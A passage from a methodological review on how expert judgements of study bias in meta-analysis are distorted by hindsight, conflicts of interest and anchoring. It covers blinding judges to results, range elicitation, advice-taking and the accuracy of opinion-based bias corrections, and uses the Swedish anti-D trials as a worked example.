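Instead of blinding judges to the results, a team might tell them to disregard the results. Turner and colleagues ask this of judges who already know the results. Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that this instruction doesn't work very well.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who did not know how it ended gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the story people thought were relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still gave it too high a probability.

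The finding has held up. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated that further experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 across 95 studies of many kinds.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) used a task closer to research. They described scientific experiments to people and told some of them the result of the first observation. Those people were more confident that later observations would give the same result than people who had only imagined it. Chen's team repeated this study too, with 608 people, and found an average effect of 0.40.

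It is hard to predict from this how knowing the result will change a reviewer's estimate of bias. A reviewer to whom the Växjö result seems natural in hindsight will see less need for a bias to explain it, and may set her estimate too low. A reviewer who finds the same figure too good to be true will set hers too high. Both have let the result influence their estimates, but their errors are in opposite directions and could partly cancel in a panel.

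Doctors judging other doctors offer a closer parallel, since they have to say whether someone did a job properly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing temporary harm to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The anaesthetists were judging work in their own field, so expertise evidently doesn't give much protection. The effect is probably weaker on someone reading a trial report, because a permanently injured patient stirs feelings that an odds ratio does not.

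### Reviewers with a stake

Some reviewers have a strong interest in the results they judge. Uttley and Montgomery (2017), in *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, collected evidence on how reviewers' interests relate to what they write. In a study of 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants, 29% had an author who worked for the drug's manufacturer. Those papers were 22 times less likely than the others to include negative statements about the drug. Reviewers' interests can also be non-financial. A study of 95 reviews of psychological therapies found that reviewers frequently included their own trials, and that in 15 reviews the authors had an undisclosed allegiance to a therapy.

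These figures concern conclusions rather than ratings of bias. A company's employees might choose different trials, emphasise different outcomes or write more favourably without misjudging anyone's methods. There is some sign that reviewers' choices follow the results. Uttley and Montgomery also cite a study of 288 Cochrane reviews, some of which had a different main outcome from the one in their protocol. The researchers warned that reviewers could have made such changes after learning what the trials had found.

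Hiding results would only partly solve this problem. An employee who knows which trials tested her company's drug can judge their methods leniently without seeing the results. With assessors like her, masking authors and funders, which Jadad and Moher tried, may help more than hiding the results.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have a routine for deciding how to correct their data before they know the result. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, recommended it to other fields in *Blind analysis* (2015). A computer program alters the data, for instance by adding a secret number to the measurements or shuffling their labels. The team then decides which data to discard, how to correct for faults in the equipment and how uncertain the answer is. The team removes the alteration and sees the real result only after making these decisions.

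Analysts on the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, couldn't know the result until they had finished their corrections. The experiment measures how fast muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. A mismatch with theory could point to unknown particles, so everyone involved knew which answer would be exciting. Two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock slightly off its stated rate and kept the true rate secret. The analysts could examine all the data, but every frequency they calculated was wrong by an amount they didn't know. When they learned the true rate in February 2021, they had their answer almost at once.

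This arrangement partly answers the objection that a judge needs the data to notice flaws. A review team could use it by having a colleague multiply all eight anti-D odds ratios by the same secret number. If the number were 2.5, Växjö's 0.24 would appear as 0.60 and the combined 0.28 as 0.70. Judges could still see which study stood out, but not whether the injection worked, so the overall size of the effect could not sway them. They might still count some of the data twice, because a judge who marks down a study for standing out is using its result.

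Hiding the results is harder with published studies. Judges often need the raw counts, and 2 cases among 529 women against 10 among 645 reveal the result. Removing the labels from the two groups would not help, since one of them includes women from before the treatment began. In physics, nobody knows the answer until the physicists reveal it, whereas a published result has usually been in an abstract for years. Physicists can also check many of their corrections with further measurements, but nobody can now examine the controls from Sweden in 1968.

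That last difference makes blinding less practical in a literature review but also more valuable, because a correction based on opinion can drift towards a convenient answer more easily than one based on a calibrated instrument.

### Experts who already know

In *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of an earlier edition of Cochrane's handbook, Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) left the decision about blinding to review authors. They noted that blinding takes a lot of time and may be impossible when the reviewers know the studies well. They added that knowing the names of a trial's authors can sometimes help reviewers make a reasonable guess about how the trial was run.

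A team could recruit people who don't know the field, but it would lose some benefits of expertise. Higgins and colleagues warn that specialists may have already made up their minds, but say they may also give more consistent assessments and have a better sense of how large a bias could be. In the pain study, agreement was 0.77 among researchers who had run several trials of pain relief, 0.67 among clinicians and 0.56 among everyone else.

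Removing the results from a summary, as Rhodes and colleagues did, works best for obscure trials. An anti-D specialist who reads about a Swedish hospital that gave a single dose of 1,250 units will probably recognise the study and may remember what it found. Large, influential studies are the hardest to disguise, and a judge's range also affects their weight the most.

### How large the effect may be

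No study has directly measured how seeing the results changes judgements about the size of a bias. The nearest evidence, from the bathing trials, shows little effect on checklist scores. The pooled figure of −0.13 standard deviations comes mostly from hiding authors and journals, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of seeing results. By analogy with Emerson's reviewers and the hindsight experiments, a plausible guess is that seeing the results shifts an average judge's estimate by up to about 0.4 times the standard deviation between judges.

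To put that in odds ratios, suppose judges who had not seen the Växjö result estimated on average that the older controls could produce an odds ratio of 0.80, with about two-thirds answering between 0.62 and 1.03. Their standard deviation would be 0.25 on the log scale, and 0.4 of that is 0.10. If seeing the result made them more suspicious by that amount, their average would fall from 0.80 to 0.72, and the corrected odds ratio would rise from 0.30 to 0.33. The imaginary reviewer who went from 0.8 to 0.5 after seeing the same result moved nearly five times as far on the log scale.

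A shift of 0.10 would rarely overturn a finding as strong as the one for anti-D. But it is slightly larger than the average bias that ROBES found for poorly concealed allocation, and pooling studies would not remove it if it went in the same direction in all of them. A judge with a reputation or a salary at stake could also shift by much more than this average.

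## Does an early guess hold later judgements in place?

A judge who estimates a bias before she sees the results may anchor on that estimate later. This does no harm if the analyst uses the first estimate unrevised, but it matters when the judge is meant to reconsider, perhaps because she made a quick guess before reading the methods closely, or because the team wants a second estimate once she knows the results.

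In the second case, some reluctance to revise is welcome, because the results are less likely to sway a judge who sticks to her first estimate. But she may resist good reasons to change it as firmly as bad ones.

### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. The experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, who said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65 (recounted in Clausen and Welsh, 2018, *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*).

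Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the median answers by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means answers moved as far as the anchor did. Here, raising the number on the wheel by 10 points raised the typical answer by about 3.6 points, although the number had nothing to do with the question.

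In most anchoring experiments, participants give a single number, but a bias panel needs ranges. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, studied whole distributions in a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance). They asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on one Saturday in February 2023. Most participants first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor of either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average, while others drew a histogram of all the prices. A control group drew the histogram without seeing an anchor.

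| | Anchor of $134 | No anchor | Anchor of $546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, given as a single number | $292 | – | $481 |
| Average price, calculated from the histogram | $339 | $363 | $418 |
| Standard deviation of the histogram | $141 | $151 | $134 |
| Skewness of the histogram | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The anchors moved the single estimates by $189 and the histograms by about $80. The anchoring index was 0.53 for single estimates and 0.16 for histograms, so anchoring was much weaker when people had to think about the full spread of prices. This is encouraging for methods that ask judges for ranges, although Holm and colleagues did not test simple ranges, and marking two limits on a scale takes less thought than drawing a 16-bar histogram.

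Both anchors also narrowed the histograms, and the high anchor removed most of the long tail towards expensive rooms, so that the distribution leaned towards the anchor. The narrowing is less certain than the other findings, because the planned measure was the standard deviation divided by the mean, and only the high anchor affected that. If an anchor narrowed a judge's range for a bias in the same way, the study being judged would get too much weight. Cutting a standard deviation from 151 to 134 reduces the variance by 21%.

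The true average price was $279.50, so the low anchor brought people's answers closer to the truth. An anchor makes an answer worse only if it pulls it away from the truth, and a judge's first impression may well be better than a number from a wheel.

### Why a number sticks

Researchers disagree about why anchors work. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value they find believable. Someone who thinks any figure between 25 and 45 is possible will stop at 25 if she starts from 10, and at 45 if she starts from 65. A rival explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the anchor could be right, they call to mind facts that fit it, and those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. Clausen and Welsh say that both explanations have support and both processes may contribute.

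Holm and colleagues describe two more explanations for anchoring. A small number may make other numbers feel larger by comparison, just as a room feels warmer to someone who has come in from the cold. Or participants may take the anchor as a hint because they assume the experimenter had a reason to mention it.

These explanations concern numbers that come from someone else, like those on the graph that Rhodes and colleagues showed their judges. A judge can't take her own earlier answer as a hint, because she knows where it came from and how little thought went into it. But she may want to appear consistent with it, a motive that doesn't apply to a number from a wheel. She also knows the reasons behind it, so if she wrote 0.8 for the Växjö controls, she can easily recall why she thought the problem was mild but has to work harder to think of reasons why it might be serious.

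Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, think that this easy access to one's own reasons explains more than the wish to be consistent does. The people in their experiments held to their own opinions even though they were alone at a computer, answering neutral questions for a reward that depended on accuracy. Members of a bias panel may feel more pressure to be consistent. If the team plans to publish every judge's ranges, as Turner and colleagues suggest for politically sensitive decisions, a judge who changes her figure does so in public.

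### Best guess first or range first

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that anchoring makes people's ranges too narrow, because people start from a best guess and adjust too little in either direction. If so, making people state their best guess first should leave their ranges just as narrow, or make them narrower.

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, tested whether an early guess holds later judgements in place and found the opposite. Participants gave ranges for quantities such as the area of Singapore. In two experiments that asked for ranges with a 50% chance of being right, about 35% of the ranges for unfamiliar quantities contained the true value when people gave only a range, compared with about 46% when they wrote down a best guess first. In a later experiment that asked for 90% ranges, the top of the range was typically 3.9 times the bottom when people gave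 only a range, and 5.6 times when they wrote a guess first. In the experiments with 50% ranges, the widening was too small to distinguish from chance.

Writing the guess down seems to have mattered. People who kept a best guess in mind without recording it gave much the same ranges as people who weren't asked to guess. Receiving someone else's guess didn't help either. People who received one moved their estimates towards it, and in one experiment only 27% of their 50% ranges contained the truth, compared with 42% for the people who had made the guesses.

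Block and Harper based their explanation on people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of their own ability to answer each question. The average was 4.3 for people who hadn't seen or written a guess, 3.5 for those who had just written their own, and 5.1 for those who had just read someone else's. Writing a guess apparently made people notice how little they knew, while reading someone else's reassured them.

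Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg (2008), in *Cognitive Errors in Estimation*, gave 56 oil and gas staff technical scenarios like those they might meet at work and asked for ranges that were 80% likely to contain the true value. As Tversky and Kahneman predicted, staff who first gave a best guess gave narrower ranges and were more overconfident. Anchors supplied by the researchers could do as much damage by shifting the whole range up or down.

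A first guess may affect experts and novices differently. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, suggested that the difference comes from round numbers. Suppose a novice thinks in hundreds and would give a range of 100 to 200. If she has to give a best guess first, she says 100, then needs a lower number for the bottom of her range, so she ends up with 0 to 200. An expert who thinks in units of 5 can take a smaller step, so rounding wouldn't hide any anchoring on her guess. The same widening could happen to a bias judge who thinks in tenths. She might mark 0.8 to 0.9 if asked only for a range, but 0.7 to 0.9 if she has already said 0.8.

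Bruza and colleagues tested the idea on 307 psychology students, using questions about Australian football and general knowledge. The table shows the typical width of the students' 80% ranges as a percentage of the true value.

| Questions and group | Range only | Best guess first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, more expert | 4.1% | 7.4% | 80% |
| Football, less expert | 11.0% | 17.6% | 60% |
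| General knowledge, more expert | 10.9% | 15.0% | 38% |
| General knowledge, less expert | 15.7% | 26.5% | 69% |

A first guess widened the ranges in every group, including the "experts", who were students who thought they knew at least as much about football as half of all Australians, or who felt fairly sure of their general knowledge. The study therefore doesn't explain why the ranges of the oil and gas staff became narrower. Bruza and colleagues concluded that the first guess had a larger effect on the less expert students, but a standard test showed no such difference, while a test they designed for the purpose showed a clear one. On the football questions, the less expert students' ranges grew by more percentage points, but the more expert students' ranges grew by a larger proportion.

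The largest of these studies, *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), found that giving the best guess first or last had no effect on the width of the ranges. Its three online experiments involved 550 adults in total, who each answered 18 questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. One group gave a best guess, then the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence in that range. The other group gave the best guess last, the order several well-known elicitation protocols recommend. The ranges averaged about 40 percentage points wide in both groups, and in two of the three experiments they were slightly narrower when the guess came first.

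Mandel and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the best guesses. They tested three types of question in each experiment and found a significant effect of order in only one of the nine tests. They concluded there was little reason to believe that constructing a range first improves accuracy.

The nine results look less negative together, because the average error was lower in all nine when the range came first. Overall, it fell from 22.1 to 20.5 percentage points in the first experiment, from 21.6 to 19.7 in the second and from 21.5 to 20.1 in the third. When Mandel and colleagues pooled the experiments, they found an improvement of 0.29 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.45). They thought this was too small to justify asking people three extra questions just to get a better guess. But a bias panel needs the range anyway, so asking for it first adds no questions.

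### What asking for an opinion changes

The order of two answers given within a minute is a mild test. A panel member may have to revise her first judgement after learning something new, which is closer to what psychologists study in experiments on advice. In these, a person makes an estimate, receives someone else's, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that she moves:

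weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 150, is advised 163 and settles on 155 has moved 5/13 of the way to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.38. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) says the average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, so people usually stay much closer to their own estimate than to the advice.

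The imaginary reviewer who wrote 0.8 for the Växjö controls was about this stubborn. When she noticed that the researchers had excluded some treated women, she lowered her estimate to 0.75 instead of 0.6, which is 22% of the way on the log scale. Her corrected odds ratio for Växjö would be 0.32, when it should be 0.40.

But a low weight of advice doesn't show that writing the first answer down caused the stubbornness. A person might cling just as hard to an opinion they never recorded. To find out, researchers have to compare people who state an opinion first with people who don't.

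In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first experiment, students estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates for each, and could then revise their own. They kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Their average error fell from 91 calories to 76, but averaging their first estimate with the other five would have cut it to 55. In the second experiment, a new group saw six other people's estimates without first recording their own, and their average error was also 76. Recording an estimate first therefore seems to have made no difference to accuracy, though the comparison is rough because it is between separate experiments.

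Having an opinion did make people's estimates less accurate. Other participants saw six estimates without knowing which food they referred to, so they had no basis for an opinion. Their average error was 66. In a third experiment, people made an estimate in this "blindfold" condition before learning the food's name. Most then changed their answers, but their average error was still 66, compared with 78 for people who had known the name from the start.

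This result favours showing judges the data on typical biases before they read about the study they are assessing. The parallel is imperfect, because the students knew no more about calories than the people whose estimates they saw. A judge who has read a study's methods has information that isn't in the average of past trials, so she would be wrong to give her own view only one-sixth of the weight.

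Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu have studied what happens when nobody asks for a first opinion. This is difficult to measure because there is no first answer to compare the final one with, so they treat the first answers as missing data. In *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity* (2023), 196 people estimated the calories in pictured meals before and after getting advice, while another 148 gave first estimates for only some of the meals. The researchers used the first group's answers to learn how a person's estimates for some meals predict their estimates for others. They then predicted the first estimates that the second group hadn't given, allowed for the error in those predictions, and calculated how far each person's estimates had moved.

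People took advice more often and gave it more weight when they had not first stated their own estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu concluded that people do not anchor on an earlier belief unless someone makes them state it. They contrasted this with a 2015 study by Rader and colleagues, in which people who had not given a first estimate moved their answers away from the advice. They suggested that people in the earlier study may have valued their own knowledge of the topic more than people value their knowledge of calories.

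*Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief* (Himmelstein, 2023) reports that asking people for a first opinion also changed how they used advice when predicting baseball games, but that an existing model of advice-taking described their behaviour poorly. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu described a probability forecasting task in which people did worse when nobody asked for their first opinion. They attribute this to a hidden confirmation bias, which suggests that people favoured advice that fitted an opinion they had never stated. A first judgement may therefore influence later ones even when nobody records it.

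Recording an early guess can even improve later judgements. In *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,800 people saw survey data on a percentage, such as the share of residents in American assisted-living centres who have dementia. Some of them first recorded what they expected and how sure they were. When the researchers compared the groups as a whole, they found that this step could bring people's updated beliefs closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes. This fits Block and Harper's idea that stating a guess makes people notice the limits of their knowledge.

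People can also revise too little for reasons other than attachment to a first guess. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people tend to give too little weight both to their prior beliefs and to new evidence. A judge who barely changes her figure after learning about the excluded women might be anchored on 0.8, or she might not see how much exclusions can matter. Removing her first figure would help only if she were anchored on it.

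### When second thoughts make things worse

Besides revising too little, a judge can replace a good first judgement with a worse one. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019) studied 150 players of an online game who predicted the exact score of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season. Players could change a prediction until kick-off, and did so for about 6% of the matches, excluding changes that looked like corrections of typing errors.

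Of the 3,582 revised predictions, 7.7% were correct. The players' first versions would have been correct 9.2% of the time, which is about 54 more correct scores. This compares two predictions of the same match by the same player, so the difference isn't just due to people revising their predictions for the hardest matches. The predictions that nobody revised were correct 9.3% of the time, almost the same rate as the first versions of the revised ones.

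Revised predictions were less accurate only for exact scores. When players changed which team they expected to win, or whether they expected a draw, they were right 36.6% of the time after the change and 35.2% before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average points in the game also hardly changed. Singleton and colleagues found that players' first predictions included more draws than their revised ones, which may explain why only exact scores suffered. The most common score in the season was 1–1, at 11.8% of matches, so a player who switches from 1–1 to a narrow win gives up a relatively likely score. But the player may be no less likely to get the result right, since a win for the stronger team is often more likely than a draw.

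Most of these revisions probably weren't responses to news, because players typically made their final prediction about a minute after their first. Singleton and colleagues speculate that players may have looked at the betting odds or thought too hard in that minute. The study is therefore better evidence against tinkering with a first judgement than against changing it for a good reason.

Forecasters who have time to follow events seem to benefit from revising their forecasts. In a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions, which collected more than 400,000 forecasts, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. This doesn't prove that small updates cause accuracy, since better forecasters may also follow the news more closely, but it gives no support for always keeping a first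 judgement.

For a bias panel, it matters whether the judge has learned anything between her two answers. If she has found a flaw in the study's methods, she has a reason to change her answer, but the experiments on advice suggest she will probably change it too little. If she has only spent longer on the same summary, the football players' experience suggests her first figure may be at least as good as her second.

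### Experts and judgements of bias

Most of the people in these experiments were students, internet users or sports fans. The study of oil and gas staff is the only one here that tested specialists on questions from their own work, and it is also the one in which a first guess made ranges narrower. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a panel of specialists for a quick best guess before they give a range. However, the study had only 56 participants, and the larger studies of non-specialists did not find this effect.

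Knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from anchors. Heywood-Smith and colleagues found that staff who knew more about the quantity in question were no less prone to bias. Clausen and Welsh asked 62 people to predict the scores of Australian football matches after seeing an anchor. Higher anchors went with higher predictions (a correlation of 0.27), but people who followed the sport closely were less affected. The researchers supplied those anchors, though, and a specialist may find it easier to dismiss someone else's implausible number than to abandon her own plausible estimate.

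No one in these experiments judged the bias of a study. Calories, hotel prices and football scores can be looked up, so people have some chance to learn how wrong their first guesses tend to be. A judge who estimates the bias from historical controls almost never finds out the answer, so she may know less about how far to trust her first impression than people who guess those quantities do.

The 2024 trial *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* comes closer to the task. In it, 108 researchers reviewed a scientific paper. One group scored a flawed version, then saw a corrected one and could revise their scores, while the other group saw only the corrected version. The flawed version got lower scores at first, but after the revision the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. These researchers were willing to abandon a recorded opinion when the reason for it had plainly disappeared.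 A bias judge will seldom have such a clear reason to change her mind, and she has to decide both whether to revise her judgement and by how much.

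## Are the judgements accurate, and are the ranges wide enough?

Hiding the results and avoiding anchors will achieve little if judges can't tell how large a bias is. Their estimates need to be about right on average, and their ranges wide enough to include the true bias when an estimate is wrong.

### When quick judgements deserve trust

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when professionals' quick judgements are worth trusting. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often choose well without comparing options. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The work must contain regular patterns, so that what the expert notices predicts what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

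Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, because they have seen many sick babies, the early signs are real, and they soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts don't meet them, and their experience helps them much less.

Estimating a study's bias meets the first condition only weakly. In ROBES, unblinded trials with subjective outcomes had an average ratio of 0.83, but they varied so much that a judge who knew this pattern perfectly would often be far off.

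The second condition is a bigger problem, because a judge almost never learns the true bias. A large randomised trial may give her some idea years later, but its result may also differ because of chance, the dose or the patients. She does quickly learn whether her colleagues agree with her, but that can make her more confident without making her more accurate.

A methodologist's skill at other parts of the job may hide the problem. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable but less good at spotting fraud. A methodologist may be excellent at noticing that staff could have foreseen which patients would get the drug. She can check that by writing to the people who ran the trial, but nobody can tell her how far this foreknowledge shifted the odds ratio.

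Statistical training doesn't guarantee good intuitions either. In their first study together, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would include in various experiments. When they relied on intuition, the experts chose badly and failed to apply rules they knew.

Kahneman and Klein also describe an error that bias judges could easily make. When people are told that a student named Julie could read fluently at age four, most guess that her university grades are equally impressive, ignoring how weakly the two are related. Similarly, a judge who thinks a study is very poor may estimate a very large bias. The procedure designed by Turner and colleagues could encourage this error, because judges rate a bias as low, medium or high and then receive a suggested range to match.

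Suppose a trial's methods look two standard deviations worse than those of a typical unblinded trial, and that such impressions correlate at 0.4 with actual bias. On the log scale, the average bias is −0.19 and the standard deviation between trials is about 0.3. Assuming the bias is as extreme as the impression gives −0.19 − 0.6 = −0.79, a ratio of 0.45. The better estimate moves only 0.4 times as far from the average, giving −0.19 − 0.24 = −0.43, a ratio of 0.65.

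A judge can't rely on her own confidence to know when she is wrong. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

Taking longer gives a judge time to look up data and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't make up for missing feedback. That time is useful, since simple formulas tend to do better than people when patterns are weak, largely because formulas are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better than people in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. This is an argument for starting from data on typical biases rather than from a first impression.

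### How well opinions match the data

Since nobody knows the true bias in a trial, researchers have compared judges' opinions with estimates from data. The largest comparison is the 2020 study by Turner and colleagues, in which six experts judged pairs of trials without seeing the results. For each of four flaws, the researchers took 30 meta-analyses from ROBES and fitted Welton and colleagues' model to estimate the bias in each trial. From the trials with a high or unclear risk in each meta-analysis, they picked the two with the highest and lowest estimated bias. Allowing for overlaps, this gave 101 pairs. Three experts judged each pair, saying which trial was more biased or that the two were equally biased.

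The experts chose "equally biased" 68% of the time, even though the model had flagged these trials as different. The table covers the cases where they judged one trial more biased than another. Kappa measures agreement among the experts, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Flaw | Judgements that called one trial more biased | Of these, number that agreed with the model | Kappa between experts |
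|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 36 of 90 | 23 (64%) | 0.43 |
| Allocation concealment | 14 of 90 | 11 (79%) | 0.46 |
| Blinding | 24 of 90 | 19 (79%) | 0.45 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 41 of 90 | 23 (56%) | 0.21 |

(The paper gives 59% for sequence generation, which doesn't match its own counts.)

An expert guessing at random would agree with the model half the time. The two figures of 79% are well above that, but they come from only 14 and 24 judgements. For 11 out of 14, a 95% interval runs from about 49% to 95%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several judgements were about the same pair. Across all four flaws, the experts agreed with the model in 76 of 115 cases (66%).

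The model is a doubtful standard, though. Both trials in a pair had a high or unclear risk for the flaw in question, and the model used no other information about their methods, so it could separate them only by their results. It essentially gave the larger estimate of bias to the trial whose result was further from those of the sound trials. The experts could see the methods but not the results, so in effect they had to guess which trial had the more unusual result.

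An unusual result can come from chance or from patients who responded differently to the treatment, so an expert who called two trials equally biased may often have been right. In 59 of the 101 pairs, Cochrane reviewers had given both trials the same ratings for at least three of the four flaws.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the summaries also contained too little detail. Some experts said they would have liked to see the original papers, so hiding the results may have kept useful information about the methods from them. The experts' median confidence was 3 out of 5 for most flaws and 2 for incomplete outcome data, where they also agreed least. They seem to have had some sense of which questions were hardest.

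The researchers concluded that adding opinion might not reduce uncertainty much compared with using data alone. The study's conference abstract, *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials* (Rhodes, Turner and colleagues), added that opinion would still be useful where data are sparse. Data are usually sparse for historical controls and for most external biases.

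### Comparing the corrected answers

Another way to assess opinions is to see how they change the final result. In *Comparison of bias adjustment in meta-analysis using data-based and opinion-based methods*, Stone, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a meta-analysis of ten randomised trials with six methods that corrected for bias and two that did not. Four of the corrections used opinion, either alone or combined with data, in the ways that Rhodes and colleagues had tried. The other two were Welton and colleagues' data-based method and a "quality effects" model devised by Suhail Doi, one of the paper's authors.

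All four opinion-based methods gave nearly the same estimate as an ordinary random-effects meta-analysis, but with more uncertainty. Stone and colleagues concluded that such methods "seem to only add uncertainty rather than bias adjust". The data-based and quality effects methods gave different estimates, close to those of the other uncorrected method, which Doi also devised.

The two uncorrected methods differ in how much weight they give small trials. Suppose a large trial has a log odds ratio of −0.1 with a variance of 0.04, and a small one has −1.0 with a variance of 0.40. If the analyst weights each by 1 divided by its variance, the large trial gets 91% of the weight and the combined odds ratio is 0.83. A random-effects analysis first adds the variance between trials to each trial's own variance. If the variance between trials is 0.33, the large trial's share falls to 66% and the combined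 odds ratio becomes 0.67. Doi's method keeps the first set of weights and allows for differences between trials by widening the interval.

The choice between these averages can therefore matter as much as a correction for bias. In an earlier conference abstract, *Bias adjustment in meta-analysis using expert opinions*, Stone and Doi reported that the opinion-based methods made no adjustment when they started from the random-effects result, but that the same opinions appeared to make one when the starting point was Doi's method. Stone and Doi thought the data-based methods gave different answers because small trials with unusual results affected those methods less.

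Rhodes and colleagues' own results are also less discouraging. In their ten sepsis trials, correcting for bias with the judges' unaided opinions moved the odds ratio from 0.58 to 0.67 and left the interval about as wide as before. They compared the corrected result with a Bayesian version of the random-effects analysis, not with either baseline that Stone and colleagues used.

A judge who thinks a flaw could have helped either side equally should widen the interval without moving its centre, so this kind of correction isn't necessarily a failure. Nobody knows the true effect in these ten trials, and a method that moves the estimate further may be moving it further from the truth.

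### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges can all agree and still be wrong. If four reviewers learned from the same textbook that poor blinding hardly matters, they may all estimate the ratio at 0.95 when it is really 0.80.

Agreement with the data has a similar weakness. The data-based estimates depend on reviewers' ratings of each trial, and the judges were experts in the same rating systems, so both could be wrong in the same way. If reviewers underestimate a flaw that trial reports seldom mention, neither the ratings nor the judges will reveal it.

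Disagreement between judges is more informative, because it limits how accurate a typical judge can be. On the plain scale in Rhodes and colleagues' study, real differences between the sepsis trials accounted for only 16% of the variation in the judges' answers. In the standard theory of measurement, the correlation between one judge's answers and the truth can't exceed the square root of that share, which is 0.40. Averaging the answers of four judges with independent errors would raise the share to 43% and the maximum correlation to 0.66.

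These limits are rough, since the interval for the 16% ran from 0% to 67%. They also concern only how well judges can tell trials apart. A panel might struggle to identify the most biased of ten trials but still estimate the average bias roughly correctly, and the average has the greatest effect on the combined result.

### When random errors don't cancel

Manzi and Forster (2018), in *Biases in Bias Elicitation*, showed that averaging judgements may give the wrong correction even when the judges' errors don't lean in either direction, because the formulas that turn judgements into corrections are nonlinear.

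For example, suppose the correct left-hand limit on Turner and colleagues' scale is 0.6 and the right-hand limit is 1. One judge marks the left-hand limit at 0.4 and another at 0.8, so their average is correct. But the analyst averages the logarithms, −0.92 and −0.22, and gets −0.57 instead of the correct −0.51. The errors don't cancel because lowering the limit by 0.2 changes its logarithm more than raising it by 0.2. The expected bias is halfway between this average and 0, the logarithm of the right-hand limit, so it is −0.28 instead of −0.26, or a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.77.

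If a and b are the correct limits and s is the standard deviation of the judges' errors, the average errors in the expected bias (μ) and its standard deviation (σ) are approximately

error in μ ≈ −s²/(4a²) + s²/(4b²)

error in σ ≈ s²/(4a²) + s²/(4b²)

The judge whose range for the Växjö controls ran from 0.6 to 1.1 had limits of 0.6 and 0.91. Errors of 0.1 would make μ too low by 0.004 (its correct value is −0.21) and σ too high by 0.01. Both effects are trivial, but they grow when a limit is close to zero. With a left-hand limit of 0.3, the error in μ would be about −0.025. Averaging the answers of more judges doesn't remove the error.

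There are two reasons to think the problem is even smaller in practice. Turner and colleagues printed their scale for additive biases with logarithmic spacing, so equal slips of the pen in either direction cancel on the log scale. They also took medians instead of averages, which should help, although Manzi and Forster say it makes no difference. If the errors are symmetric, as many judges will put μ too high as too low, and the median of a large panel will be correct.

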